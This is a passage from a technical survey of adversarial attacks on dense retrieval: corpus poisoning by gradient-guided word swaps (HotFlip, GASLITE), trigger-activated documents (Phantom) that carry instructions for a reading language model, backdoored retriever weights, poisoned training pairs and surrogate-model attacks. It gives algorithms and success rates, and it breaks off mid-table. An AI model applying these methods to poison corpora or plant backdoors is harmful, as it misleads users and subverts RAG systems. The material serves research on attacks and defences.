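# Adversarial attacks on dense retrieval: surrogate models, poisoned training pairs and what each attack assumes

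## How dense retrieval works and where an attacker can interfere

Dense retrieval searches text by meaning. A neural network, called a dense retriever, turns each document in a collection (the corpus) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and does the same with the user's query. The system then returns the documents whose vectors best match the query's. Search engines and question-answering systems use dense retrievers, as does retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using retrieved documents.

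An attacker who controls what the retriever returns controls much of what the user or the language model reads. The attacker can change documents so that an intact retriever ranks them highly, or tamper with the retriever so that it ranks unchanged documents wrongly. Researchers have made both attacks work in experiments, but they assumed quite different powers for the attacker. Much of the disagreement in the field is over which of those powers a real attacker would have.

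### Two encoders and a score

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) set out the standard design in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. They used two copies of BERT, an early language model. One, E_q, encodes queries and the other, E_p, encodes documents, an arrangement known as a dual encoder. The score of a document p for a query q is the dot product of their vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_q(q)\cdot E_p(p)$$

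A dense retriever can score a passage against a question by taking the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. "Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering" used vectors with 768 entries and split English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

The method is fast because the two encoders process queries and documents separately. The operator can encode the whole corpus once, store the vectors in an index, and encode only the query when a user types it. The search then returns the k highest-scoring documents (the top-k), with k usually between 20 and 100. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the dense retriever's top 20 contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, the standard formula for keyword search. Unlike BM25, a dense retriever can match "bad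 guy" with "villain".

Encoding documents separately from queries also helps an attacker, because each document's vector is fixed before any query arrives. A well-placed document can therefore be retrieved for any query whose vector is close to its own.

In a toy case with two-number vectors and k = 2, the query q is (1, 0) and the corpus holds documents A at (0.9, 0.1), B at (0.7, 0.3) and T at (0.2, 0.9). The scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, so the retriever returns A and B. The attacker wants users to see T.

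### What training rewards

Nothing in the dot product itself makes relevant documents score well. Training has to arrange that, using training pairs: a query and a document that the retriever should match to it. The usual objective is a contrastive loss, which pulls a query towards its paired document and away from others:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p_j^-)/\tau}}$$

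Here p⁺ is the paired document and each p⁻ is a negative, a document the trainer treats as a wrong answer. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly differences in score affect the loss (Karpukhin and colleagues left it out, which is equivalent to τ = 1). The fraction is the paired document's share of the total, and the loss falls towards zero as that share approaches one.

Suppose A is the right document for q, B and T are the negatives, and τ is 0.1. A's share is then 88%, B's is 12% and T's is under 0.1%, for a loss of about 0.13. Each training step pushes a negative's score down in proportion to its share, so B gets roughly 150 times the push that T gets. B is a hard negative, a non-matching document that resembles the right answer. Trainers look for hard negatives because the model soon learns almost nothing from easy ones. Karpukhin and colleagues took one hard negative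 per question from BM25's top results. They added 127 more negatives per question, with little extra computation, by reusing the right documents for the other questions in the same training batch (in-batch negatives).

The basic method has changed little since. *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) replaces BERT with large language models but keeps the dual-encoder form and the loss, with 15 hard negatives per query and 512 candidate documents in all. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) estimates that a fixed set of hard negatives improves MRR@10, a measure of how high the first right answer ranks, by 6–7% and increases training time by a third.

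The amount of training data has grown. For the openly licensed *Qwen3 Embedding* models, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write about 150 million training pairs, far more than anyone could read, and kept about 12 million of the better ones for a second round of training.

The contrastive loss treats every training pair (q, p⁺) as correct, so anyone who can alter the pairs can change what the retriever learns to match. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) put grammar errors into both the query and the passage in some pairs, and the retriever learned to match ungrammatical queries with ungrammatical documents.

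### From the retriever to the answer

After retrieval, a slower second model called a reranker often reorders the results by reading the query and each retrieved document together. Because it must run once for every pair of query and document, it can handle a few hundred candidates but not a corpus of millions. The reranker of Zhang and colleagues, for instance, is a language model that judges whether a document fits the query, and its score comes from the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". In RAG, the language model that generates the answer then reads the documents that remain.

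As Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models*, an attacker's document must get past the retriever before the reranker can raise it. Getting past the retriever may not be enough, but the reranker may matter less than it used to. Shrestha and colleagues found that reranking the top 200 results of their strong retrievers added at most 2.2 points of nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the first ten results on a 100-point scale. An operator who drops the reranker for this reason also removes a second model that the attacker would have had to get past.

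### Documents, training pairs or weights

An attacker can alter the documents, the training pairs, or the retriever's weights (the numbers the network learns during training). In the toy case, the simplest attack is to edit T. If new wording moves its vector from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.8, 0.5), T scores 0.8 and passes B to rank second. This is corpus poisoning, which means adding or editing documents without changing the retriever.

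The attacker can instead leave all three documents alone and build a backdoor into the query encoder. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a query contains a trigger, such as a particular word. The backdoored encoder still maps the ordinary query to (1, 0), so the retriever still returns A and B. When the query contains the trigger, the encoder maps it to (0.3, 0.95), and T ranks first with a score of about 0.92.

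| Document | Original vector | Clean query, nothing altered | Clean query, T edited to (0.8, 0.5) | Triggered query, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.90, returned | 0.90, returned | 0.37 |
| B | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.70, returned | 0.70 | 0.50, returned |
| T | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.20 | 0.80, returned | 0.92, returned |

The system returns the edited T to everyone who asks q, including an operator running tests, while the backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger.

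Whether an attack succeeds can also depend on how the retriever scores vectors. A plain dot product gives higher scores to longer vectors as well as to those better aligned with the query, while Shrestha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both compare only direction. If the toy retriever also compared only direction, the edited T would score 0.85 to B's 0.92 and miss the top 2, but the backdoor would still work.

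*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) builds a real version of this second attack. The attacker supplies a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that others can download and use. The victim runs it over a corpus that the attacker has not touched, and the checkpoint keeps one chosen document from that corpus among the top results whenever the trigger appears. Unlike in the toy case, the victim also encodes the corpus with the supplied model, so the documents' vectors can shift as well as the query's.

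Poisoned training pairs can produce the same kind of retriever less directly. The victim does the training, so the attacker can't be sure that the altered pairs will have the intended effect.

### Six kinds of access

Papers usually describe an attacker as having white-box access (knowledge of the target's weights) or black-box access (no knowledge of the weights and at most a view of the outputs). These labels don't specify what the attacker can do to the corpus or the training data, or how much the attacker knows about the users, so it helps to consider six kinds of access separately.

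An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to a text would move its score. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients to choose word replacements, a method called HotFlip. The *Qwen3 Embedding* weights are public, so an attacker who learns that a target runs one of those models can get its weights without breaking into anything.

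An attacker who sees only the system's outputs has weaker access, and how much they see varies. Liu and colleagues gave their attacker only the final ranked list, after reranking, and used such lists to train a surrogate, a model that the attacker controls and attacks in place of the hidden one. Other attackers can get the vectors themselves through a commercial interface. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), calls such in-between cases grey-box.

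An attacker may be able to add to the corpus without being able to read it, or the other way round. Tran and colleagues regard insert-only access as the realistic case: the attacker can add documents, for instance by editing a public website that the system collects, but cannot read or delete the rest. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) assume much the same in *Phantom*, where a spam email or a malicious download puts a single file on the victim's computer and the attacker knows nothing about the other files. Xu and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the victim indexes published scientific papers or official technical documentation, and an attacker can download the same texts but cannot change the victim's copy.

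An attacker who controls training data gets altered pairs into the set that someone else uses to train a retriever. This requires no knowledge of the model, including its weights or gradients, but it can require a lot of other access. Long and colleagues call their attack more practical because it doesn't need weights or gradients. In their main experiments, though, the attacker altered 20% of the training data and also placed 10,000 documents in the corpus. Whether that is easier than learning which public model a company uses depends on the company.

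The last kind is knowledge of users' queries, and papers often leave it implicit. The attack by Liu and colleagues promotes a document for one particular query, which the attacker must know. Zhong and colleagues needed only a sample of typical queries, and tested their documents on other queries they had held back. *Phantom* needs even less, only a word or name that some users will type, such as "LeBron James".

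In agentic search, a language model writes its own follow-up queries, which are harder for an attacker to predict because even the user does not know what they will be. But in the system that Xu and colleagues attacked, every follow-up includes the user's original question, so a trigger in that question is present in every round.

### What counts as success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted queries for which attacker content appears in the top-k results. This rate is hard to interpret without k. Long and colleagues report 18.9% at k = 5 and 46.0% at k = 50 for grammatically faulty versions of Natural Questions queries, using the same retriever and poisoned corpus. For a backdoor, the rate on clean queries also matters, because a low rate keeps the attack hidden. In the same study, it was 0.5% at k = 5 and 2.3% at k = 50.

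Some studies count attacked documents instead of queries. Liu and colleagues, for example, measure the share of documents initially outside the candidate set that enter it after editing. This share depends heavily on the documents' original rank. On a collection of web documents with a candidate set of 100, their method succeeded for 92.3% of documents that had ranked between 101 and 200, and for 50.2% of those from beyond rank 1,000.

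In RAG and in agents, "attack success rate" may refer to the final answer rather than to retrieval. *MemPoison* (2026), a study of attacks on the stored memory of language-model agents, reports a separate retrieval success rate for poisoned content in the top-k and reserves "attack success rate" for responses that follow the attacker's content. The two rates can differ widely. For AgentPoison, an earlier attack that plants a few documents in an agent's memory, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) gives 81.2% for retrieval and 62.6% end to end. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists the same attack with an average success rate "above 80%", which matches only the retrieval figure.

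Poisoning rates can be confusing because they have different denominators. A corpus poisoning rate is the attacker's share of all the documents that the retriever searches, while a training poisoning rate is the share of training pairs that were altered. The attack of Long and colleagues poisons 0.048% of the corpus and 20% of the training data. The first rate is about 400 times smaller, but the two can represent similar counts because a corpus is so much bigger than a training set. In a corpus of 21 million documents, 0.048% is about 10,000 documents. In a training set the size of the one that Karpukhin and colleagues drew from Natural Questions (58,880 questions), 20% would be about 11,800 pairs.

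The two rates also measure different kinds of effort. A poisoned document has to outrank other documents at search time to appear in the results, whereas a poisoned training pair changes the weights used to score every document. A supplier who trains the retriever controls the whole training set, so the training rate hardly constrains that attacker. Xu and colleagues poisoned 9.1% of the training examples for one of their attacks and did not alter the corpus.

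### Two senses of "backdoor"

In most of machine learning, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour built into a model. Some retrieval papers also use the word for a document that an unmodified retriever returns only when a query contains a chosen trigger. The clearest case is *Phantom*, an attack that Chaudhari and colleagues call "backdoor poisoning", although they state that it works without tampering with training. Under the definitions above, it is corpus poisoning with a trigger, because the attacker optimises the text of one document so that its vector lies close to the vectors of queries that contain the trigger and far from those of other queries.

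Later papers handle the overlap in different ways. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) groups *Phantom* under "backdoor" with TrojanRAG, an attack that trains a compromised retriever. Tran and colleagues also call both backdoors, but distinguish test-time backdoors in documents from training-time backdoors in a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* proposes the terms "contextual" and "model-weight" backdoors for much the same distinction.

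The distinction matters most when someone has to repair the system. Removing the planted document from the corpus ends an attack like *Phantom*. But if the backdoor is in the retriever's weights, the retriever stays compromised even after the operator rebuilds the corpus from clean sources.

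## Attacks that assume the retriever's weights are known

Corpus poisoning is easiest to carry out and to study when the attacker has the retriever's weights. The attacker can then run the retriever privately and try out any wording. Most of these attacks are based on HotFlip, a word-replacement method that Zhong and colleagues brought to corpus poisoning in 2023. The attacks have become much stronger since then.

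### Why researchers study the worst case

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) give the fullest defence of assuming that the attacker knows the retriever's weights in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*. They first argue that many retrievers in use are public. By February 2025, MiniLM, a small open retriever, had been downloaded more than 300 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Seven of the ten top-performing retrievers were also open models.

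The second argument is that a failed attack is weak evidence that a retriever is safe, because the attack may have been a poor one. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested several attacks on the same task, getting a chosen message into the top 10 for queries on a given topic. Pasting sample queries into the document worked for 1% of queries on average, Zhong and colleagues' method for 16%, and Ben-Tov and Sharif's own attack, GASLITE, for 61%.

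Attackers who lack the weights can run the same kind of optimisation on a surrogate model. Improvements to known-weight methods therefore also improve surrogate attacks, provided that the resulting text transfers to the target. How often a real attacker would know the weights is still disputed.

### Choosing words by gradient

Zhong and colleagues look for a passage a that scores as highly as possible, on average, against a set Q of sample queries:

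$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} E_q(q)\cdot E_p(a)$$

The difficulty is that text is discrete. A retriever reads it as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. The attacker also cannot try every combination. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculate in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that a passage of 30 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,500 has about 10¹³⁵ possible versions.

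HotFlip narrows the search by using the gradient. Inside the network every token t has its own vector, e_t, and the gradient with respect to that vector shows which direction of movement would raise the score fastest. This gives an estimate of what happens when token t′ replaces token t:

$$\text{change in score} \approx (e_{t'} - e_t)\cdot \nabla_{e_t}\,\mathrm{sim}(q,a)$$

The term for the old token is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can rank the whole vocabulary with a single matrix multiplication. The estimate is rough, because a gradient describes small movements and swapping a token is a large one. When Su and colleagues checked it, the gradient's first choice was truly the best swap only 9% of the time, and the best swap was among its top ten 58% of the time. The attack therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist:

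1. Start with a 50-token passage taken at random from the corpus.
2. Pick one token position at random, along with a batch of 64 sample queries.
3. Use the gradient to shortlist 100 replacement tokens.
4. Run the retriever on each candidate passage, and keep the best one if it improves the average score.
5. Repeat for 5,000 steps.

One passage can rarely be close to queries on every subject, so Zhong and colleagues use several. They first sort the sample queries with k-means, an algorithm that divides vectors into k groups around k centres, and then write one passage for each group. The passages read as gibberish with traces of the topic. For example, the one for a group of basketball questions contains "rookie", "russell" and "bulls".

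### The first results and a repeat of them

Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful on a held-out query if any attacker passage reached the top 20 results. They tested retrievers including DPR, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, and Contriever, which learned from text without human-labelled training pairs. A single passage succeeded on 84.2% of Natural Questions queries against Contriever but on none against DPR. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on at least half the queries against every single-vector retriever they tested.

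Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions from both studies.

| Retriever | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, rerun | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-MS (further trained on MS MARCO) | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
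| DPR (trained on Natural Questions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| DPR (trained on several datasets) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues reproduced the main pattern, but the figure for Contriever-MS was 48.4% in their rerun and 0.5% in the original paper. They suspect a typing error and had received no reply from the original team when they published.

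The passages for Contriever also worked on subjects they were not written for. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions succeeded on 94.1% of queries in a collection of financial questions and 76.1% in a collection of scientific papers. To test whether this was because the new queries resembled some of the training queries, Zhong and colleagues inserted, for each new query, only the passage that worked best on the most similar training query. Success on the scientific papers fell to 25.2%, so most of the earlier success there had come from passages aimed at quite different questions.

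The attack was less effective against two other kinds of search system. Against ColBERT, which represents each text by many vectors instead of one, 50 passages of 250 tokens succeeded on 20.1% of queries. Against the keyword formula BM25, the optimisation produced passages that repeated a single word, such as "what", which did not succeed on any query.

Attackers usually want to convey a message, which gibberish alone can't do. Zhong and colleagues therefore began each passage with a fixed false claim about chemtrails and optimised only the remaining tokens. The success rate on Contriever dropped to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten. At 59.6%, a user would see the claim after about two searches.

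Su and colleagues later improved the search. At each step, their method considers every token position and takes the few best candidates from each, whereas HotFlip takes many candidates from one random position. With one passage against ANCE, their method reached a success rate of 80.92% on Natural Questions, 15.24 points higher than HotFlip. The comparison between methods is useful, but the rates are inflated because the passage had to outrank only a 10,000-passage sample of the corpus. The gap implies that HotFlip's rate was about 66% in that test, compared with 1.0% against the full 2.7 million passages.

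### Aiming at the average query

GASLITE starts from what the attacker actually wants, which is a place in the top k for as many queries as possible. A passage gets there when its score exceeds ε_q, the score of the kth-best passage already in the corpus. The ideal objective would therefore be a count:

$$\max_a\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{sim}(q,a) > \epsilon_q\right]$$

The attacker cannot optimise this directly. Computing ε_q requires reading the corpus, and a count that jumps from 0 to 1 provides no useful gradient. Ben-Tov and Sharif replace the count with the score itself, which brings back the average-similarity objective. They then use the fact that a dot product is linear:

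$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} E(q)\cdot E(a) = \left(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\right)\cdot E(a)$$

A passage's average score against all the queries equals its score against their mean. For example, the queries (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have the mean (0.8, 0.4). A passage at (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 and 0.7 against the two queries, an average of 0.6, which is also its score against the mean. The attacker can therefore compute one target vector in advance and search for text that matches it, however many queries there are.

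When Li and colleagues reran HotFlip, they used the same shortcut on batches of queries and cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware, with little loss in attack success.

The average is an imperfect substitute for the count, because a passage can raise its average by scoring even higher on queries where it already succeeds. In practice, though, the average score and the share of successful queries rose together as GASLITE ran. Ben-Tov and Sharif also simulated a perfect optimiser by placing a vector exactly at the mean, without finding any text that produces it. GASLITE achieved most of this simulated attack's success on every retriever, so having to produce real text reduced its success fairly little.

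GASLITE improves on HotFlip's search in three ways. It changes up to 20 token positions per step instead of one. It averages the gradient over 50 slightly altered copies of the passage, which makes the shortlist more reliable, and it discards any token sequence that would change when converted to text and tokenized again.

An attacker who edits a web page inserts text, and the retriever may not split that text into the tokens the attacker chose. Zhong and colleagues had assumed direct control of the tokens. When Ben-Tov and Sharif made this older attack insert real text and carry a fixed message, 100 passages reached the top 10 for only 4.4% of varied queries on Contriever. GASLITE reached 93.6% under the same conditions, so the low score was due to the older attack rather than any strength in Contriever.

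### How much the attacker knows about the queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker who "knows all" has the exact query. One who "knows what" has a sample of queries about a concept, such as Harry Potter or mortgages, and must succeed on other queries about that concept. One who "knows (almost) nothing" has only a broad sample of queries on all subjects. The table shows how often GASLITE got a passage into the top 10 on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries. The concept columns average over eight concepts.

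| Retriever | Score | Exact query, 1 passage | Concept, 1 passage | Concept, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 100% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| ANCE | dot product | 100% | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | dot product | 100% | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| Arctic | cosine | 100% | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
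| E5 | cosine | 100% | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| GTR-T5 | cosine | 100% | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | cosine | 100% | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | cosine | 100% | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

When the attacker knows the exact query, the adversarial passage always ranks first. The results for concept queries are more worrying in practice, because someone spreading a rumour about a public figure knows roughly what people will ask but not how they will phrase it. Ten adversarial passages, about 0.0001% of the corpus, reached the top 10 for more than half the concept queries on six of the nine retrievers. Attacking all subjects at once is much harder, except on Contriever.

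The attacker may not need a sample of real queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif had a language model write about 250 queries per concept, and attacks built on these sometimes did as well as attacks built on real ones. Li and colleagues used no queries and instead targeted the average embedding of the corpus's passages. This attack succeeded against Contriever for over 80% of queries in two small collections when attacker passages made up 0.01% of the corpus, but it barely affected DPR.

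*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that also needs no queries but starts from an existing document. A small network shifts the document's token vectors so that the decoded words change as much as possible while the vectors stay close to where they were. This produces a nonsensical document that ranks about where the original does. Generating it takes under two minutes, a quarter of the time the fastest HotFlip version takes.

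The mean-query objective doesn't strictly require the weights either, because an attacker who can buy vectors can get some of the benefit of having them. *TROPT* (2026), which presents a software framework for optimising text against models, applies the objective to E5 and to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose vectors are available only through a paid interface. Against each model, ten passages in the MS MARCO corpus became visible for most Harry Potter queries.

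### Tests on working software

To test whether the attack works outside a benchmark, Ben-Tov and Sharif used OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that can answer questions from a user's documents. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books and kept the default settings, including the retriever, MiniLM. They then inserted ten passages from their earlier MiniLM experiment at random points in the first book. Each passage opened with a description of Harry as "a self-absorbed hero".

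The application split the books into chunks by its own rules, often mixing the attacker's text with J. K. Rowling's. Even so, the attacker's text reached the top 3 for 65% of the 20 test questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative about Harry. Without the optimised words, the message reached the top 3 for 5% of questions and turned no answers negative. The sample is small, and the questions were about how the books portray Harry, which favours the attack. But the passages were written for a different corpus, and the retriever was one of the less vulnerable ones in the table.

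In a second test, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and promoted it by adding ten passages to MS MARCO, where about 115,000 passages mention the iPhone or related terms. They also added 200 passages advertising rival phones. Ten ordinary advertisements for the invented brand never reached the top 10 for held-out phone-buying queries on E5. Ten optimised ones reached it for 76.2% of queries, about the same as the iPhone's 75.0%.

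### A document that waits for one word

GASLITE's passages appear for anyone who asks about a topic, whereas the document in *Phantom*, the attack by Chaudhari and colleagues on an unmodified retriever, waits for a trigger. To write it, the attacker takes n ordinary queries, makes a second copy of each with the trigger added, and uses HotFlip to minimise:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\mathrm{sim}(a, q_i) - \mathrm{sim}(a, q_i \oplus \text{trigger})\right]$$

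The first term pushes the document away from the ordinary queries, and the second pulls it towards the same queries with the trigger added. When the score is a dot product, linearity means that the best document lies in the direction in which the trigger moves the average query. A document that simply repeated the trigger never reached the top results.

On Contriever, with triggers such as "netflix" and "xbox", the optimised document missed the top 5 for between 0% and 10.7% of test queries. The document also contains instructions for the language model that reads it. With the trigger "LeBron James", the document reached the top 5 for 96% of queries, and Llama 3 8B gave the hostile answer the attacker wanted for the same percentage.

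Chaudhari and colleagues also tried *Phantom* on Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA application that answers questions from files on the user's computer. They did not know which retriever it used, so they optimised the planted document on Contriever. With NVIDIA's default collection of gaming articles and the trigger "Xbox", the document ranked first and the application wrote a hostile answer. With a collection of Enron emails and the trigger "credit", the application printed the emails it had retrieved. These demonstrations did not measure success rates, and they show only that a document built on one retriever can sometimes work on an unknown one.

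### Why Contriever is a poor guide

Contriever is unusually easy to attack, and many of the strongest results so far come from attacks on it. These include the single passage that succeeded on 84.2% of queries, the success across subjects, and *Phantom*'s low failure rates.

Adversarial passages succeed against Contriever mainly because its plain dot product rewards long vectors. In the attack without queries by Li and colleagues, adversarial passages had an average vector length of 8.51 on Contriever, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. A vector five times as long can outscore a much better-aligned one, which helps explain why these passages work on unrelated subjects. On Dragon+, another dot-product retriever, adversarial passages averaged only 70.87, compared with 65.65 for normal passages, and the attack had little effect. Zhong and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since capping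 the length of passage vectors on Contriever at 1.75 reduced their attack's success from 99.4% to 0.6%.

Training data may also affect vulnerability. Contriever is the only one of GASLITE's nine targets that was not trained on MS MARCO, and even pasting in sample queries works on it to some extent. But Contriever-MS was trained on that collection, and one passage still succeeded for 99.2% of concept queries, so unfamiliar data can't fully explain the vulnerability.

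Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product retrievers are more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity, which compares only direction. With ten passages per concept, the four dot-product retrievers average 79% and the five cosine retrievers 52%. Without the two Contriever models, the dot-product average drops to 58%, which weakens the support for their conclusion. A dot product lets an attacker raise a passage's score by lengthening its vector, but retrievers differ greatly in how much text can lengthen their vectors, and nobody has explained why.

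Cosine retrievers most likely differ in vulnerability because some cluster their vectors more tightly than others. In some models, even random pairs of texts get high similarity scores because all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. E5 is one such model, while MiniLM spreads its vectors more evenly, and the more concentrated models tended to be easier to attack. If the queries about a concept lie in a narrow cone, a single passage near its centre can be close to most of them. *MemPoison* reports the same trend for attacks on agents' memories, where E5 was again easier to attack than aMPNet.

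Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that training retrievers to spread their vectors out might therefore protect them. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* and found no consistent gain in robustness. For now, concentration is more useful as a sign that a retriever may be vulnerable than as something to fix.

In the same study, HotFlip was much more effective against Contriever than against current models. Li and colleagues ran the attack with full access to the weights of eight retrievers, using 50 passages on Natural Questions. It succeeded for 94.8% of queries on Contriever, 21.2% on BGE-M3, 5.2% on Qwen3 and none on GTE. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the success rate rose to 55.0% on BGE-M3 and 11.0% on Qwen3 but stayed at zero on GTE.

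These rates are an upper bound only for HotFlip, though Li and colleagues describe them as a worst case. Against the smallest Qwen3 Embedding model, GASLITE got ten passages into the top 10 for 43.0% of concept queries on average, and for 74.2% of those about Harry Potter. The two studies are not directly comparable, because queries about one concept are an easier target than all of Natural Questions, and Li and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models tend to be more robust. Still, a low HotFlip score is weak evidence that a retriever is safe from an attacker who has its weights.

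## Attacks that imitate a hidden retriever with a surrogate

Many researchers consider the realistic attacker to be an outsider. A company that wants its product page to rank higher usually can't get the search engine's weights, but it can type queries, read the results and rewrite its own page. Spammers have manipulated keyword search this way since the early web. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh et al., 2024) treats white-box attacks mainly as research tools and black-box attacks as the most realistic threat to commercial systems.

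An outsider has no gradients from the hidden model, so they can't directly use the attacks in the previous section. They can instead train a surrogate to reproduce the hidden model's rankings and optimise text against the surrogate. Later work followed the approach of MCARA, an attack that Liu and colleagues published in 2023.

### Copying a search system from its results

Liu and colleagues attacked a system that combines the dense retriever coCondenser with the reranker PROP. The attacker sends a query and gets back K documents in the reranker's order. K was 100 for MS MARCO's 3.21 million web documents and 1,000 for its shorter passages.

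Each list provides training data without anyone judging relevance. The attacker treats the top document as the positive example, the rest of the list as hard negatives, and documents returned for other queries as random negatives. The attacker then trains a BERT dual encoder on these examples with a contrastive loss, much as an ordinary developer would.

The lists carry information about both models, because the retriever alone determines which documents are included and the reranker sets their order. An attacker who sees all K results therefore knows where the retriever's cut-off falls, and the attack has to get a document across it.

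The surrogate worked well. On the web documents, it scored 38.6 on the ranking measure MRR@100, and the target scored 41.7. These scores show only that the surrogate was a good search engine, and two good search engines can rank documents differently. Running the same attack with the target's own weights was a more direct test. It raised the share of documents that reached the top 100 only from 69.9% to 71.1%, so using the surrogate reduced the attack's success rate by about one percentage point. The conditions were favourable, however, because the attacker's queries came from the same collection that Liu and colleagues had used to train the target.

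### Moving one document with synonyms

MCARA promotes one document for one query. The obvious approach is to pull the document's vector towards the vectors of the documents already on the list. But those documents usually cover several aspects of the query, and pulling one vector towards all of them at once can blur the direction. MCARA therefore works with several versions of the vector:

1. The attacker encodes the K listed documents with the surrogate and sorts them into clusters with k-means, using 5 clusters for documents and 10 for passages. Liu and colleagues call the centre of each cluster a "viewer".
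2. A small neural network makes one version of the target document's vector for each viewer. Each version stays close to both the original vector and its viewer.
3. The attacker finds the documents outside the list that lie closest to the target document. These are the "counter-viewers", and the attacker updates them as the document changes.
4. A contrastive loss measures how much closer each version is to its viewer than to the counter-viewers.
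5. The gradient of this loss shows which words have most influence on it. The attacker selects the top 50 words in a document, or the top 20 in a passage.
6. The attacker shifts the vectors of those words in the direction that lowers the loss, and then replaces each word with a synonym that fits the shifted vector.

With w_i for the versions, v_i for the viewers and u_j for the counter-viewers, the loss is:

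$$L = -\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{w_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{e^{w_i\cdot v_i/\tau}+\sum_j e^{w_i\cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

This is the loss used to train retrievers, except that each version of the document takes the query's place. Suppose there is one viewer and one counter-viewer, and τ is 0.1. If the document scores 0.5 against the viewer and 0.7 against the counter-viewer, the viewer's share is 12% and the loss is 2.13. If edits swap the two scores, the share rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

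To keep the text readable, the attack rejects synonyms that make a sentence too unlikely under a language model, and it uses only synonyms that already occur somewhere in the listed documents. The second rule probably also helps the attack, because it steers the new wording towards the vocabulary of pages that already rank well. Liu and colleagues did not test its effect separately.

### Results on MS MARCO

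Liu and colleagues chose 30 documents to promote for each of 500 queries. For the web documents, ten of the 30 had originally ranked between 101 and 200 (easy), ten between 201 and 1,000 (middle) and ten beyond 1,000 (hard).

The table compares MCARA with four other attacks. Query stuffing picks a random point in the document and overwrites the words that follow with words from the query. A TF-IDF attack, named after a keyword-weighting formula, uses synonyms to replace the words that matter most for the query. PRADA and PAT are surrogate attacks designed for rerankers. PRADA swaps in synonyms, while PAT adds a short string of trigger words. The table also includes a variant of MCARA that uses a single vector for the document instead of several.

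| Attack | Top 100: easy | Top 100: middle | Top 100: hard | Top 10: easy | Top 10: middle | Top 10: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF synonyms | 40.9% | 28.0% | 14.4% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| PAT | 70.2% | 36.0% | 27.1% | 26.5% | 13.7% | 7.9% |
| PRADA | 74.7% | 43.1% | 33.0% | 28.4% | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| Query stuffing | 88.1% | 58.0% | 35.8% | 37.8% | 27.2% | 15.1% |
| MCARA, single vector | 85.1% | 58.6% | 44.1% | 36.8% | 25.6% | 18.3% |
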